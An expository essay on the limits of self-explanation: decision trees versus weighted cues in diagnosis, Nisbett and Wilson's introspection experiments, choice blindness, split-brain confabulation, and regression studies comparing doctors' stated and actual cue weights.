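In the rival account, a diagnosis involves no sequence of tests to report. The brothers Dreyfus and Dreyfus criticised the step-by-step models of early artificial intelligence and contrasted them with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. The builder of a network supplies examples instead of rules, and the network adjusts its internal numbers until it responds to situations with suitable actions. In diagnosis, all of a patient's findings can affect the network's answer together.

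A much simpler program that adds up points shows how this differs from a tree. Suppose the program gives the answer A whenever the patient's total is 4 or more:

| Finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if present | +2 | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −2 |

The patient with findings 1, 2, 4 and 6 scores 2 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 5, so the answer is again A. But finding 1 now matters, because without it the score would be only 3. The explanation "findings 1, 2 and 4" was wrong about the tree, but here it lists everything that favoured the diagnosis and omits only finding 6, which counted against it. The same explanation can therefore be inaccurate about one program and nearly right about another, even when both give the same answer for the same patient.

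An accurate explanation of this kind may still be ungrounded. If the program takes its reasons from a stored record of disease A, those reasons match the points only because both reflect which findings usually accompany the disease, so a programmer could change the points without changing the explanation.

With six findings and simple addition, the program could print every number it used. A neural network may use thousands of numbers or more, and the effect of one finding may depend on the others. Suppose that findings 1 and 4 add nothing separately but add 4 points when they occur together. No single answer is then correct for how many of those points belong to finding 1. Any short list of reasons is a summary, and two accurate summaries may differ. A programmer could still record every step of the network's arithmetic, but none of those steps would be checking finding 2 and then moving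 on to finding 4.

Memory for past cases could work in a similar way. Suppose a doctor remembers individual patients instead of a general description of each disease. Two had disease A, one with findings 1, 2 and 4 and the other with findings 2, 4 and 5. A third had disease B, with findings 1 and 6. Her new patient has findings 1, 2, 4 and 6, and so shares three findings with the first patient, two with the second and two with the third. If each shared finding counts as one vote for that patient's disease, A gets five votes and B gets two. Finding 1 adds one vote to each disease, so it doesn't affect the margin.

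If the doctor says the new patient reminds her of one she saw last year, she may be right but leave out the other two who influenced her. If she instead lists the symptoms of disease A, the list may sound like a textbook, but she may be putting it together for the first time because someone asked, having remembered only the patients and not a description of the disease.

### What evidence could separate the accounts

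Researchers already disagreed in the 1980s about how recognition works. VanLehn (1984), in *A Critique of the Connectionist Hypothesis That Recognition Uses Templates*, disputed the view that people recognise things by using templates and not rules. (Connectionism models the mind with neural networks.) Simon argued that reportable thought proceeds largely one step at a time because attention and short-term memory are so limited, and that networks of neurons work in parallel. He wrote that it was not yet clear which kind of model had the advantage for events lasting between a few thousandths and a few hundredths of a second, the level at which he placed EPAM.

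An experimenter could tell the two invented programs apart by changing the patient slightly:

| Patient's findings | Answer from the tree | Answer from the points |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | A | A (score 5) |
| 2, 4 and 6 (finding 1 removed) | A | not A (score 3) |
| 1, 2, 3 and 6 (finding 3 replaces finding 4) | C | A (score 5) |

A researcher could vary staged cases for real doctors in the same way. If removing one typical symptom never changed a doctor's diagnosis, but removing another always did, no matter how many other symptoms pointed to the disease, this would suggest that she was following a decision tree. If other symptoms could make up for a missing one, and her confidence fell gradually as the researcher removed symptoms, this would suggest that she was weighing them together.

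Timing and learning could provide further evidence. If the doctor uses a tree, she should take longer to recognize a disease when the path to it contains more tests. After she learns about a new disease that resembles A, she should also begin to rely on a symptom she used to ignore, but only for patients who would previously have reached the same end of the tree. If she weighs everything together, learning about the new disease could change the weight she gives many symptoms for all her patients.

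Ordinary patients rarely provide such a clear test. People with findings 2 and 4 usually have finding 1 as well, so statistical estimates of cue use from their cases may fit either account. In a staged case, the doctor would have to answer before she had time to reason deliberately, or the experiment would measure that reasoning instead of her recognition. Even a good experiment might rule out only one particular tree or set of weights. A large enough tree can reproduce the results of weighing with a separate branch for every combination of findings, and a points program in which two findings dominate can behave like a small tree.

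The existing studies do not settle whether people recognize a pattern by following a tree of tests or by weighing many cues together. The chess simulation shows that an EPAM tree can reconstruct many positions, and Simon regarded programs that perform a task as a rigorous test of whether the proposed process is sufficient for it. But more than one process can be sufficient, so the simulation's success doesn't show that people use a tree. The interviews with nurses identified possible cues but not how the nurses combined them.

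Much research on medical diagnosis has concentrated on a different distinction, between a default way of thinking and a more deliberate one that can intervene. Monteiro (2013), in *Diagnostic Reasoning*, reports that this version of the two-system theory, which she labels "default/interventionist", has received the most attention in the field. Either a tree or all-at-once weighing could be the default, so evidence that a doctor relied on the default would not show which of the two the doctor had used.

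Nurek and Kostopoulou's experiment with family physicians showed that the diagnosis a physician already favoured affected how she rated later cues that supported both possible diagnoses equally. A program that gives each cue a fixed number of points would not behave like this, and neither would a simple decision tree, but a network in which the emerging answer influences how it treats later evidence could. However, the physicians rated cues one by one while thinking aloud, and they may recognise a disease at a glance differently.

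## How people explain themselves when they did not notice the cause

A doctor may recognise a disease without being able to say how she did it, but if a student asks for her reasons, she will usually give some. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, tried to explain where such reasons come from. A man who has just recalled his mother's maiden name can seldom say more than that it came to him, yet he will readily explain why he took a job or why he dislikes a neighbour. Earlier psychologists had doubted that people can observe their own thinking, but they had relied mostly on studies of perception and memory and had not explained why people answer questions about it so fluently.

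### What Nisbett and Wilson claimed

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report accurately how a stimulus, such as a line in a job application or an object's place on a table, affected a judgement, a choice or another response that involved inference. When people do report such an effect, they may be judging whether that kind of stimulus would plausibly cause that kind of response, rather than remembering the process. They base this judgement on a theory that they already hold or make up on the spot. On this view, their reports are sometimes correct, but only because the theory happens to fit the case.

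For example, a man who enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his worst enemies hadn't come. This check would keep him from giving an obviously wrong reason, but it wouldn't tell him why he enjoyed the party. The hypothetical diagnostic program had the same limitation when it left out findings the patient didn't have.

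Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, feeling and planning better than an observer does, but they denied that she can observe the mental process connecting a cause to its effect. They claimed that people's reports of causes are often wrong, and that even correct reports come from theories about causes. The second claim goes much further than the first and is harder to test.

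### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it. A similar survey of 378 people, with four different nightgowns, also showed a preference for the right.

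Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that the shoppers should have named position as a cause of their choice. They develop an objection that Smith and Miller raised in 1978. People usually examined the stockings from left to right. If each person followed the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one", the rule would always select the last pair, on the far right, because the pairs were identical. A shopper who said she had chosen by quality would then be describing her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shoppers were unaware of how they chose, the interviewer would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs one after another.

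Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that people might carry over a shopper's habit of holding off on choosing the first items they see. The two sides largely agree about what may have happened, but disagree about what a correct report should contain. "This pair seemed the best" may accurately describe the last step in the shopper's choice, but it omits the reason that identical stockings seemed to differ. She was also wrong to deny that position had made any difference.

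A philosophical rereading, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes the related objection that researchers have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and have treated remembering and reasoning about oneself as introspection. On this view, the stocking experiment tells us little about whether people can observe themselves deciding. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the experiment to dismiss introspection altogether. But people who ask for an explanation often want to know the causes too. If a hiring panel prefers a candidate because it interviewed her last, an accurate account of how impressive she seemed won't help the earlier candidates.

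### Why "Tide"?

Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. They expected the pair to make students more likely to say "Tide", an American brand. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair raised the average frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%.

Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

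To check those answers, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the word pair had influenced. The result ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for others. At 244%, about 24 students reported an influence for every 10 estimated to have been influenced. The students' answers were a poor guide to the size of the effect.

The same figures make it hard to say that any particular student was wrong. If 100 students learned a pair and 20 gave the expected word, about 10 of them would probably have given it anyway. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" might have been one of those 10. Even if the pair influenced him, he might not have thought of Tide unless his mother also used it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that participants may therefore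 have been right to name something else as more important.

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causality in a way that made it impossible for participants to detect. In the word-pair experiment, for example, the effect is a difference between people who learned a pair and people who didn't, but each student knew only their own case.

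### Two cords and a useless hint

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment by Norman Maier (1931) in which the experimenter knew much more about what had helped people solve the problem. Two cords hung from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and other equipment. Maier asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people found three solutions, such as lengthening one with an extension cord, but missed a fourth.

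In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for them to hold one and reach the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. When Maier asked how they had thought of this, they said things like "It just dawned on me." After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint.

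Some of the people who saw the swinging cord had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help people solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not. This is better evidence that people choose a cause by its plausibility, because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does. However, Maier meant the useful hint to look accidental, so people may not have attended to it, which is how Ericsson and Simon explain many such errors. Researchers have since adapted Maier's design to language models by planting hints in their questions.

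One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees, and that the solution had appeared at the same time. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he had this image and that it may have helped him, but they call it an intermediate result, not the process that solved the problem. They say the same of an acquaintance who remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, because his answer doesn't explain how he thought of the uncle.

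Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson held a position that could not be falsified and never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The treatment of these two answers shows why. If anything a person can report counts as a result, no report could count as a report of the process. "I got 315" would also be only a result, even though it tells a listener how someone multiplied 17 by 45. If a process is a series of steps, then thinking of the uncle was one of them, and the acquaintance reported it correctly. He couldn't say how one step produced the next, but that is a narrower failure than having no access to the process.

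### Strangers who give the same reasons

If people explain themselves by applying common theories, someone who was never in the situation should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details:

- whether the file described her as physically attractive
- whether it described her academic record as superb
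- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers judged the applicant's intelligence, her flexibility, her likely sympathy with clients and how much they liked her. They then said how each detail in her file had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file, answered general questions instead, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. Nisbett and Bellows measured each detail's actual effect by comparing the judgements of readers who had received it with those of readers who had not.

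| Judgement | Correlation between readers' reports and strangers' predictions | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly reported what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but strangers predicted those effects just as well (0.98). On the other judgements, both groups did badly and made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories, which work for intelligence because people share clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's would be, which amounts to a test for privileged access.

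After reanalysing the experiment, Smith and Miller argued that several studies by Nisbett and his associates had used inappropriate statistical tests, and that this one gave clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, and averages can obscure what individuals know. Suppose that half the readers liked the applicant more because she spilled the coffee, the other half liked her less by the same amount, and every reader reported the effect on them correctly. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. A stranger who predicted no effect would look as accurate as the readers, despite being wrong about every one of them.

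Agreement between two people also doesn't show that they reached their answers in the same way. A reader might remember being impressed by the academic record, while a stranger might guess that it would impress her. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that tests of Nisbett and Wilson's hypothesis were confounded because they used similarity between participants and observers as evidence.

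Newell and Shanks cite three later studies in which people did better than observers at predicting or explaining their own responses. Those results count against the claim that outsiders generally do just as well. They don't by themselves show that people remember the process, because Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for some such advantages. For example, a man may know from experience that he hates strangers slapping him on the back. He can then explain his dislike of a particular stranger better than an observer could, but he may still be inferring the cause from what he knows about himself.

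### What a fair question would look like

Newell and Shanks set four standards for testing whether someone was aware of an influence:

- **Reliability:** the answer should not depend on things that left the behaviour itself unaffected, such as a wish to look sensible.
- **Relevance:** the question should be about information that actually guided the decision.
- **Immediacy:** the researcher should ask during the task, if asking doesn't change it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
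- **Sensitivity:** the person should have good conditions for remembering, such as the same cues that were present when she decided.

On their account, the question about the stockings' position fails on relevance. Its reliability is also doubtful because, as Nisbett and Wilson admitted, people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a film while a power saw made a noise in the corridor. The experimenter later apologised for the conditions and asked whether the noise had affected their ratings. It had no detectable effect, but 55% of the students said that it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson thought the students had reasoned that noise spoils films, but the students may instead have taken the apology as a hint about the expected answer.

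The objection about relevance is harder to apply to an experiment in which students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly, and half saw him behave coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the cold version denied that their dislike of him had affected these ratings, and said that these traits had made them like him less. They disliked him while they were making the ratings, so they hadn't forgotten an earlier feeling. They seem to have reversed cause and effect, though here again the evidence comes from differences between groups.

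Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision-making they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of awareness. A poor measure can produce the result the researcher hopes for, because it counts forgetting, embarrassment and misunderstanding as unawareness. But if a study fails Newell and Shanks's standards, that doesn't make it evidence that people were aware of the influence.

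Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would make mistakes, so their experiments can't be used to estimate how often everyday explanations are wrong. They acknowledged this, and also that their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence participants.

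### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to identify individual reports that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

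Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later claim of detection raised the total to no more than 26%. People noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the swapped face had. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked dark hair. Such a reason can't have led to the original choice. Other participants mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they must have retained something from the original decision. Many reports were too general to classify, such as "she has a nice face", which could describe either woman.

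The researchers also had raters compare these reports with reports on ordinary trials, without telling them which were which. The raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people make up their reasons on ordinary trials too, and that truthful reports are the exception. The comparison can't establish that, because people can sound equally sure whether they are remembering a reason or inventing one.

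Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have known her reasons when she chose. She may have picked the first woman for her smile, forgotten the face within seconds, and answered from the picture in her hand. That would be a failure of memory, which the trick encourages by giving her another face to describe. Even so, her answer shows that she can give a reason without drawing on the process that produced her choice, and without noticing that she has done so.

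Newell and Shanks's concern about sensitivity applies to the measure of detection. Johansson and colleagues concede that a forced-choice test would probably have revealed more detections, and that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. They chose a more natural situation because people rarely check their choices so suspiciously in everyday life. However, they did ask participants increasingly specific questions afterwards. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would notice such a swap.

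The effect occurs with food and drink as well as with photographs of faces. In one experiment, shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it (Hall, 2010, *Magic at the Marketplace*). The researchers secretly switched the contents before the second sample, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss such changes after researchers account for attention, engagement with the task and social effects.

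Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement. This suggests that people may judge whether they got what they chose partly by whether they made the movement they intended. If so, a person who points to the photograph she wants may have little reason to question the one she receives.

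Split-brain patients provide a more extreme case. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. As *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* explains, an experimenter can show a picture mainly to one half by placing it to the left or right of the point the patient is looking at. Each half of the brain receives what appears on the opposite side of that point.

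In MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes a patient who saw a chicken claw on one side and a snow scene on the other. Asked to point to a related picture with each hand, the patient pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* adds that only the left half of his brain could talk, and it had not seen the snow. On a page hosted by The Planetary Society, Gazzaniga says the patient explained that the claw went with the chicken and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

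The experimenter knew what had caused the patient's choice, but the half of the patient's brain that controlled speech had no ordinary access to that cause. He still explained the choice fluently, by connecting the shovel with the picture shown to that half. One remark can't show whether he was convinced of his explanation or was offering a sensible guess. It also can't show how often people with intact brains do the same, since they normally have the connections between the two halves that he had lost.

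### When an inferred report is right

These experiments support the claim that people sometimes infer their reasons instead of remembering them, which is narrower than the claim Nisbett and Wilson made. The clearest evidence comes from the participants who credited Maier's useless hint and from those who explained their choice by citing features of a face they had rejected.

People can infer a reason without feeling that they are guessing. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel certain when there are few possible causes, and when those causes are plausible and easy to notice or remember. These conditions can all hold even if the cause a person names had no effect. They offered this as a prediction for others to test, and the reports on swapped faces fit it, since raters judged them to be as confident as the other reports.

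Experience may not correct a mistaken explanation. A man who wrongly blames his insomnia on stress can nearly always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well during his most stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him.

An inferred report can still be accurate. If a stranger hits a man and leaves, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, though he may have worked this out exactly as a bystander would. Inference is less reliable when the real cause is something people seldom think of as a reason, such as the order in which they saw things, a tone of voice, or the absence of a friendly gesture. Nisbett and Wilson also expected reports to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and fill the gaps with what usually matters.

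A doctor who infers her reasons for a diagnosis will probably get them right if she reached it the way she was taught, because the same training shaped both her judgement and her beliefs about how she judges. She is more likely to get them wrong if she relied on something her training never mentioned, which may be what her student most needs to learn.

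## Measuring which cues moved a judgement and comparing them with what the expert says

A researcher can learn which symptoms a doctor relies on, without trusting her explanation, by asking her to judge many patients and seeing how her answers change with their symptoms. Psychologists began studying clinicians this way in the 1950s, and call the method policy capturing or judgement analysis. It yields a separate set of cue weights for each doctor, which the researcher can compare with what she says she relies on. Unlike most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the doctor sees all the variation in symptoms that the researcher uses to calculate her weights.

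### Estimating the weights

Suppose a researcher describes patients with a rash and asks the doctor how likely each is to have shingles, from 0 to 100. The descriptions vary in whether the rash is on one side only, whether pain came first, and whether the patient is over 50. The researcher then fits an equation to her answers:

judgement = constant + (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + (weight 3 × cue 3) + error

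Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Regression chooses the constant and the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If every combination of cues appears equally often, a cue's weight is the doctor's average judgement of patients who have it minus her average judgement of those who don't.

Suppose the constant is 5 and the weights are 54, 27 and 9. The researcher asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one mattered. Hoffman (1960) gave his participants the same task in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*.

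| Cue | Estimated weight | Share of total | Share she states | Weight implied by her statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rash on one side | 54 | 60% | 40% | 36 |
| Pain came first | 27 | 30% | 30% | 27 |
| Over 50 | 9 | 10% | 30% | 27 |

A young patient with a one-sided rash and no earlier pain scores 5 + 54 = 59 on the estimated weights. An older patient who had pain first, but whose rash is on both sides, scores 5 + 27 + 9 = 41. The doctor's stated weights reverse the scores, to 41 and 59, so a student who followed her explanation would rank these two patients in the opposite order from her.

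Many studies measure insight by the correlation between the estimated and the stated weights. Here the correlation is high, at 0.92, even though the doctor's stated weight for age is three times the estimated one.

Researchers also disagree about what a cue's importance is. Hoffman defined it as the cue's share of the variation in judgements that the equation can predict:

relative weight = (standardised weight × correlation between cue and judgement) ÷ R²

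Standardised weights are rescaled so that cues in different units can be compared, and R² is the proportion of the variation in judgements that the equation predicts. When the cues are unrelated, each standardised weight equals the cue's correlation with the judgements, so the numerator of Hoffman's measure is the weight squared. Squaring 54, 27 and 9 gives shares of about 78%, 20% and 2%. A doctor who answered "60, 30 and 10" would have described the equation correctly, but by Hoffman's measure she would seem to underrate the main cue and overrate the minor ones. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, notes that most measures of importance amount to a cue's contribution to the variation. Some of the experts' apparent lack of insight in this research may come from that choice of measure.

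The weights also depend on the patients. If nearly all of them were over 50, age could explain little of the variation in the doctor's answers, however seriously she took it. When she divides her 100 points, she may be thinking of the patients in her own practice.

The researcher also needs many judgements from each doctor. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, planned to send Canadian doctors 16 case descriptions that varied in eight clinical details. That design can show what influences doctors as a group. For one doctor, the researcher would have to estimate a weight for each detail, plus a constant, from only 16 answers, so her lapses would hardly average out.

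### Cues that occur together

Real symptoms tend to occur together, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. Suppose that 95 of 100 patients have both a one-sided rash and earlier pain, or neither. A doctor who gives the rash a weight of 54 and the pain 27 would judge those 95 patients the same way if the weights were reversed. Only her judgements of the other five can show which cue matters more to her, and if she is distracted while judging two of them, the estimates may change a lot. The sum of the two weights, 81, can still be estimated reliably.

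If two cues have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r²). Here r is about 0.9 and the factor about 5.3, so the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as it would be for unrelated cues.

When cues are correlated, regression can make experts appear to use fewer cues than they do. Harries describes a study by Phelps and Shanteau (1978) in which a standard regression on correlated cues detected at most three. When the researchers tested each cue separately, seven to eleven were related to the judgements. The same people used nine to eleven cues when the researchers made the cues independent. Separate tests can overcount cues, because a cue the expert ignores can still be related to her judgements if it is correlated with one she uses.

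Researchers therefore often write descriptions of imaginary patients in which the cues vary independently. Doctors can judge such patients much as they judge real ones. In one study, rheumatologists' ratings of real patients had an average correlation of 0.9 with their ratings of written versions of the same patients. But varying the cues independently produces combinations that doctors seldom see. Harries suggests that an expert may recognise a familiar group of symptoms from one or two key features. If the rest of the group is missing, she may still respond to those features alone, and the researcher will conclude that she uses very few cues.

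### Doctors say they use more cues

In a 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that people usually credit minor cues with more influence than they have, and the few major cues with less. Harries cites a clear example from 1970, in which students judged nations on four cues. Of these students, 98% said they had used all four, but the analysis detected this in only 26%.

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, found the same pattern in family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. The 35 doctors said how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug for each of 130 imaginary patients. A computer showed 13 cues per patient, and correlations between cues were all below 0.20. Afterwards, the doctors rated each cue's influence from 0 to 10, with a minus sign if it made them less likely to prescribe.

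| Cue | Doctors with a significant weight (of 33) | Doctors who said they used it (of 34) | Average estimated weight | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 | 0.38 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 22 | 31 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 | 0.17 | 6 |
| Smoking | 14 | 30 | −0.09 | −3.5 |
| High blood pressure | 8 | 32 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 | 0.06 | 7 |
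| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 28 | 0.09 | 6 |

On average, about four of the 13 cues had significant weights for each doctor, but the doctors claimed to have used about ten each. Evans and colleagues suggest that doctors know which risk factors are medically relevant but find it too hard to weigh them all together.

The count of four is probably too low. A weight is significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and a small but real influence can fail this test when a doctor judges only 130 patients. Only six doctors had a significant weight for hardened arteries, but the average weight for all 33 was 0.09. If the other 27 had ignored this cue, the six would have had to average about 0.5, which is higher than the group's average for cholesterol. Some of the 27 probably used the cue a little and were right to say so.

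They still exaggerated how much hardened arteries mattered. The median rating for hardened arteries was two-thirds of the rating for cholesterol, but the average estimated weight was only about a quarter of cholesterol's.

When doctors said they had ignored a cue, its weight in their judgements was usually near zero, but when they said they had used a cue, they might not have. Their denials are better evidence that a cue was ignored than its absence from a think-aloud record, because these doctors had to answer about every cue.

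Across the studies that Harries reviewed, the average correlation between stated and estimated cue weights ranged from 0.2 to about 0.7, and she calls the overall level of insight moderate. In a 1986 study of 89 physicians who assessed rheumatoid arthritis, equal weights predicted the judgements of 49 physicians better than the weights those physicians stated.

People are also inconsistent. When they judge the same cases twice, their two sets of answers typically correlate at about 0.7, and one study found correlations for individuals ranging from 0.19 to 0.93. No set of weights, stated or estimated, can closely describe someone whose answers to the same cases keep changing. Stated weights tended to predict judgements worst in studies where the best-fitting equation also predicted them badly.

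### Cues that doctors looked at

A doctor might overstate a cue's influence because she remembers reading it. To test this, researchers had 30 family physicians choose which facts about each patient to see before deciding whether to prescribe. According to *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the physicians' ratings of each cue's influence resembled the pattern of what they chose to look at, but not the weights estimated from their decisions.

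We would expect this from Ericsson and Simon's model. A doctor who reads that a patient's father had a heart attack may later recall the fact, but she never attended to how many points it added to her judgement, so she didn't store that number. When asked about weights, she may instead say what she considered. If so, "I took the family history into account" is true in the sense that she looked at it and thought about it, but a student will probably take it to mean that the family history changed her decision.

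Harries also found support for a second explanation, that doctors describe an ideal way of deciding. The doctors resembled one another more in their stated weights than in their estimated weights, as expected if they drew on the same training. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a doctor who has learned that family history matters will also deliberately look at it. But general beliefs can't fully explain what people report, because in an earlier study by Reilly and Doherty, people's ratings changed depending on whether they gave them before or after making the judgements.

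A doctor might also use a cue only in certain cases. If she consults the family history only when the cholesterol level is borderline, its average weight over all her patients will be small, yet she will be right to say that it decided some cases. Harries tested whether the doctors' apparent lack of insight came from fitting simple additive equations to more complicated thinking, and rejected that explanation. When studies have let people describe more complicated rules, those rules have generally predicted their judgements less well than an additive equation did.

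### Prediction without description

Hoffman cautioned that even an equation that predicted every judgement would not prove that the mental process had been discovered. He imagined a judge whose answers always equal X + Y. They also equal the positive square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, provided that X + Y is not negative, so the judgements can't show which calculation the judge performed. He called such equations "paramorphic", a word he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have different crystal structures but the same chemical formula, so the formula describes both correctly without distinguishing them.

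The square root is an artificial example, since nobody would suspect a clinician of using it. A more realistic problem is that an additive equation can closely imitate a rule that adds nothing up. Suppose a doctor is certain to prescribe if a patient has high cholesterol and wants the drug, and otherwise never prescribes. If the four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting equation is:

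likelihood of prescribing = −25 + (50 × high cholesterol) + (50 × wants the drug)

The equation gives 75 for patients with both cues, 25 for patients with one, and −25 for patients with neither, but its correlation with her decisions is 0.82. Harries reports that Slovic and Lichtenstein found such correlations tend to be in the 0.80s and 0.90s for artificial tasks and in the 0.70s for more realistic ones, so a researcher might be satisfied with this result. The equation is still wrong about the doctor's rule, which she describes exactly when she says "I need both."

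Hoffman compared one expert's description of how he made his judgements with a plain weighted sum. The expert, a psychologist, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, and explained at length that he looked for patterns and considered some scores in pairs. Hoffman turned this account into an equation that multiplied the paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme ones. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for the weighted sum. Hoffman remarked that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

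Hoffman's own argument implies that the result can't settle how the psychologist thought. Hoffman's equation also simplified the psychologist's account. The psychologist had said that he generally wanted at least two of three particular scores to be well above average before he gave a high rating, and the equation contained no such count. Hoffman acknowledged that he was arguing from a sample of one.

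Verbal reports can also supply reasons that weights leave out. Eleven of the Plymouth doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe for smokers, although smoking raises the risk of heart disease. In interviews, some doctors said treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient still smoked. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient changed his behaviour, and some asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. Any of these reasons could produce the same negative weight. A researcher could try to distinguish them by adding a patient who had just given up smoking, but would have been unlikely to think of this without the interviews.

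### Recognising one's own weights

The other main reply to the evidence of poor insight is that people may know their weights better than they can state them. Dividing 100 points among a dozen cues is an unfamiliar task, and people are generally poor at judging the strength of statistical relationships. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students judge possible roommates. According to Harries, the students could pick out their own estimated weights from the other participants' far more often than chance.

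Harries tested whether family doctors could recognise their own cue weights about ten months after making their judgements. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of cue weights, one of them the doctor's own, and chose the three most likely to be theirs. Someone guessing would include the right chart 25% of the time. For decisions about cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) included their own chart, as did 12 of 30 (40%) for migraine drugs. Only one of eight did so for hormone replacement therapy, though that group is too small to show much.

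These results are evidence that doctors know something about their weights, but a doctor could recognise her own chart with very little knowledge. If she remembers that she refuses to treat smokers, she only has to find a chart with a large negative bar for smoking. She might also choose the chart closest to how she believes she decides, which could be her own even if it matches her beliefs poorly. Harries found that doctors who recognised their weights for cholesterol drugs had stated them only slightly more accurately than those who did not. The average correlations were 0.68 and 0.63, and the difference was not statistically significant.

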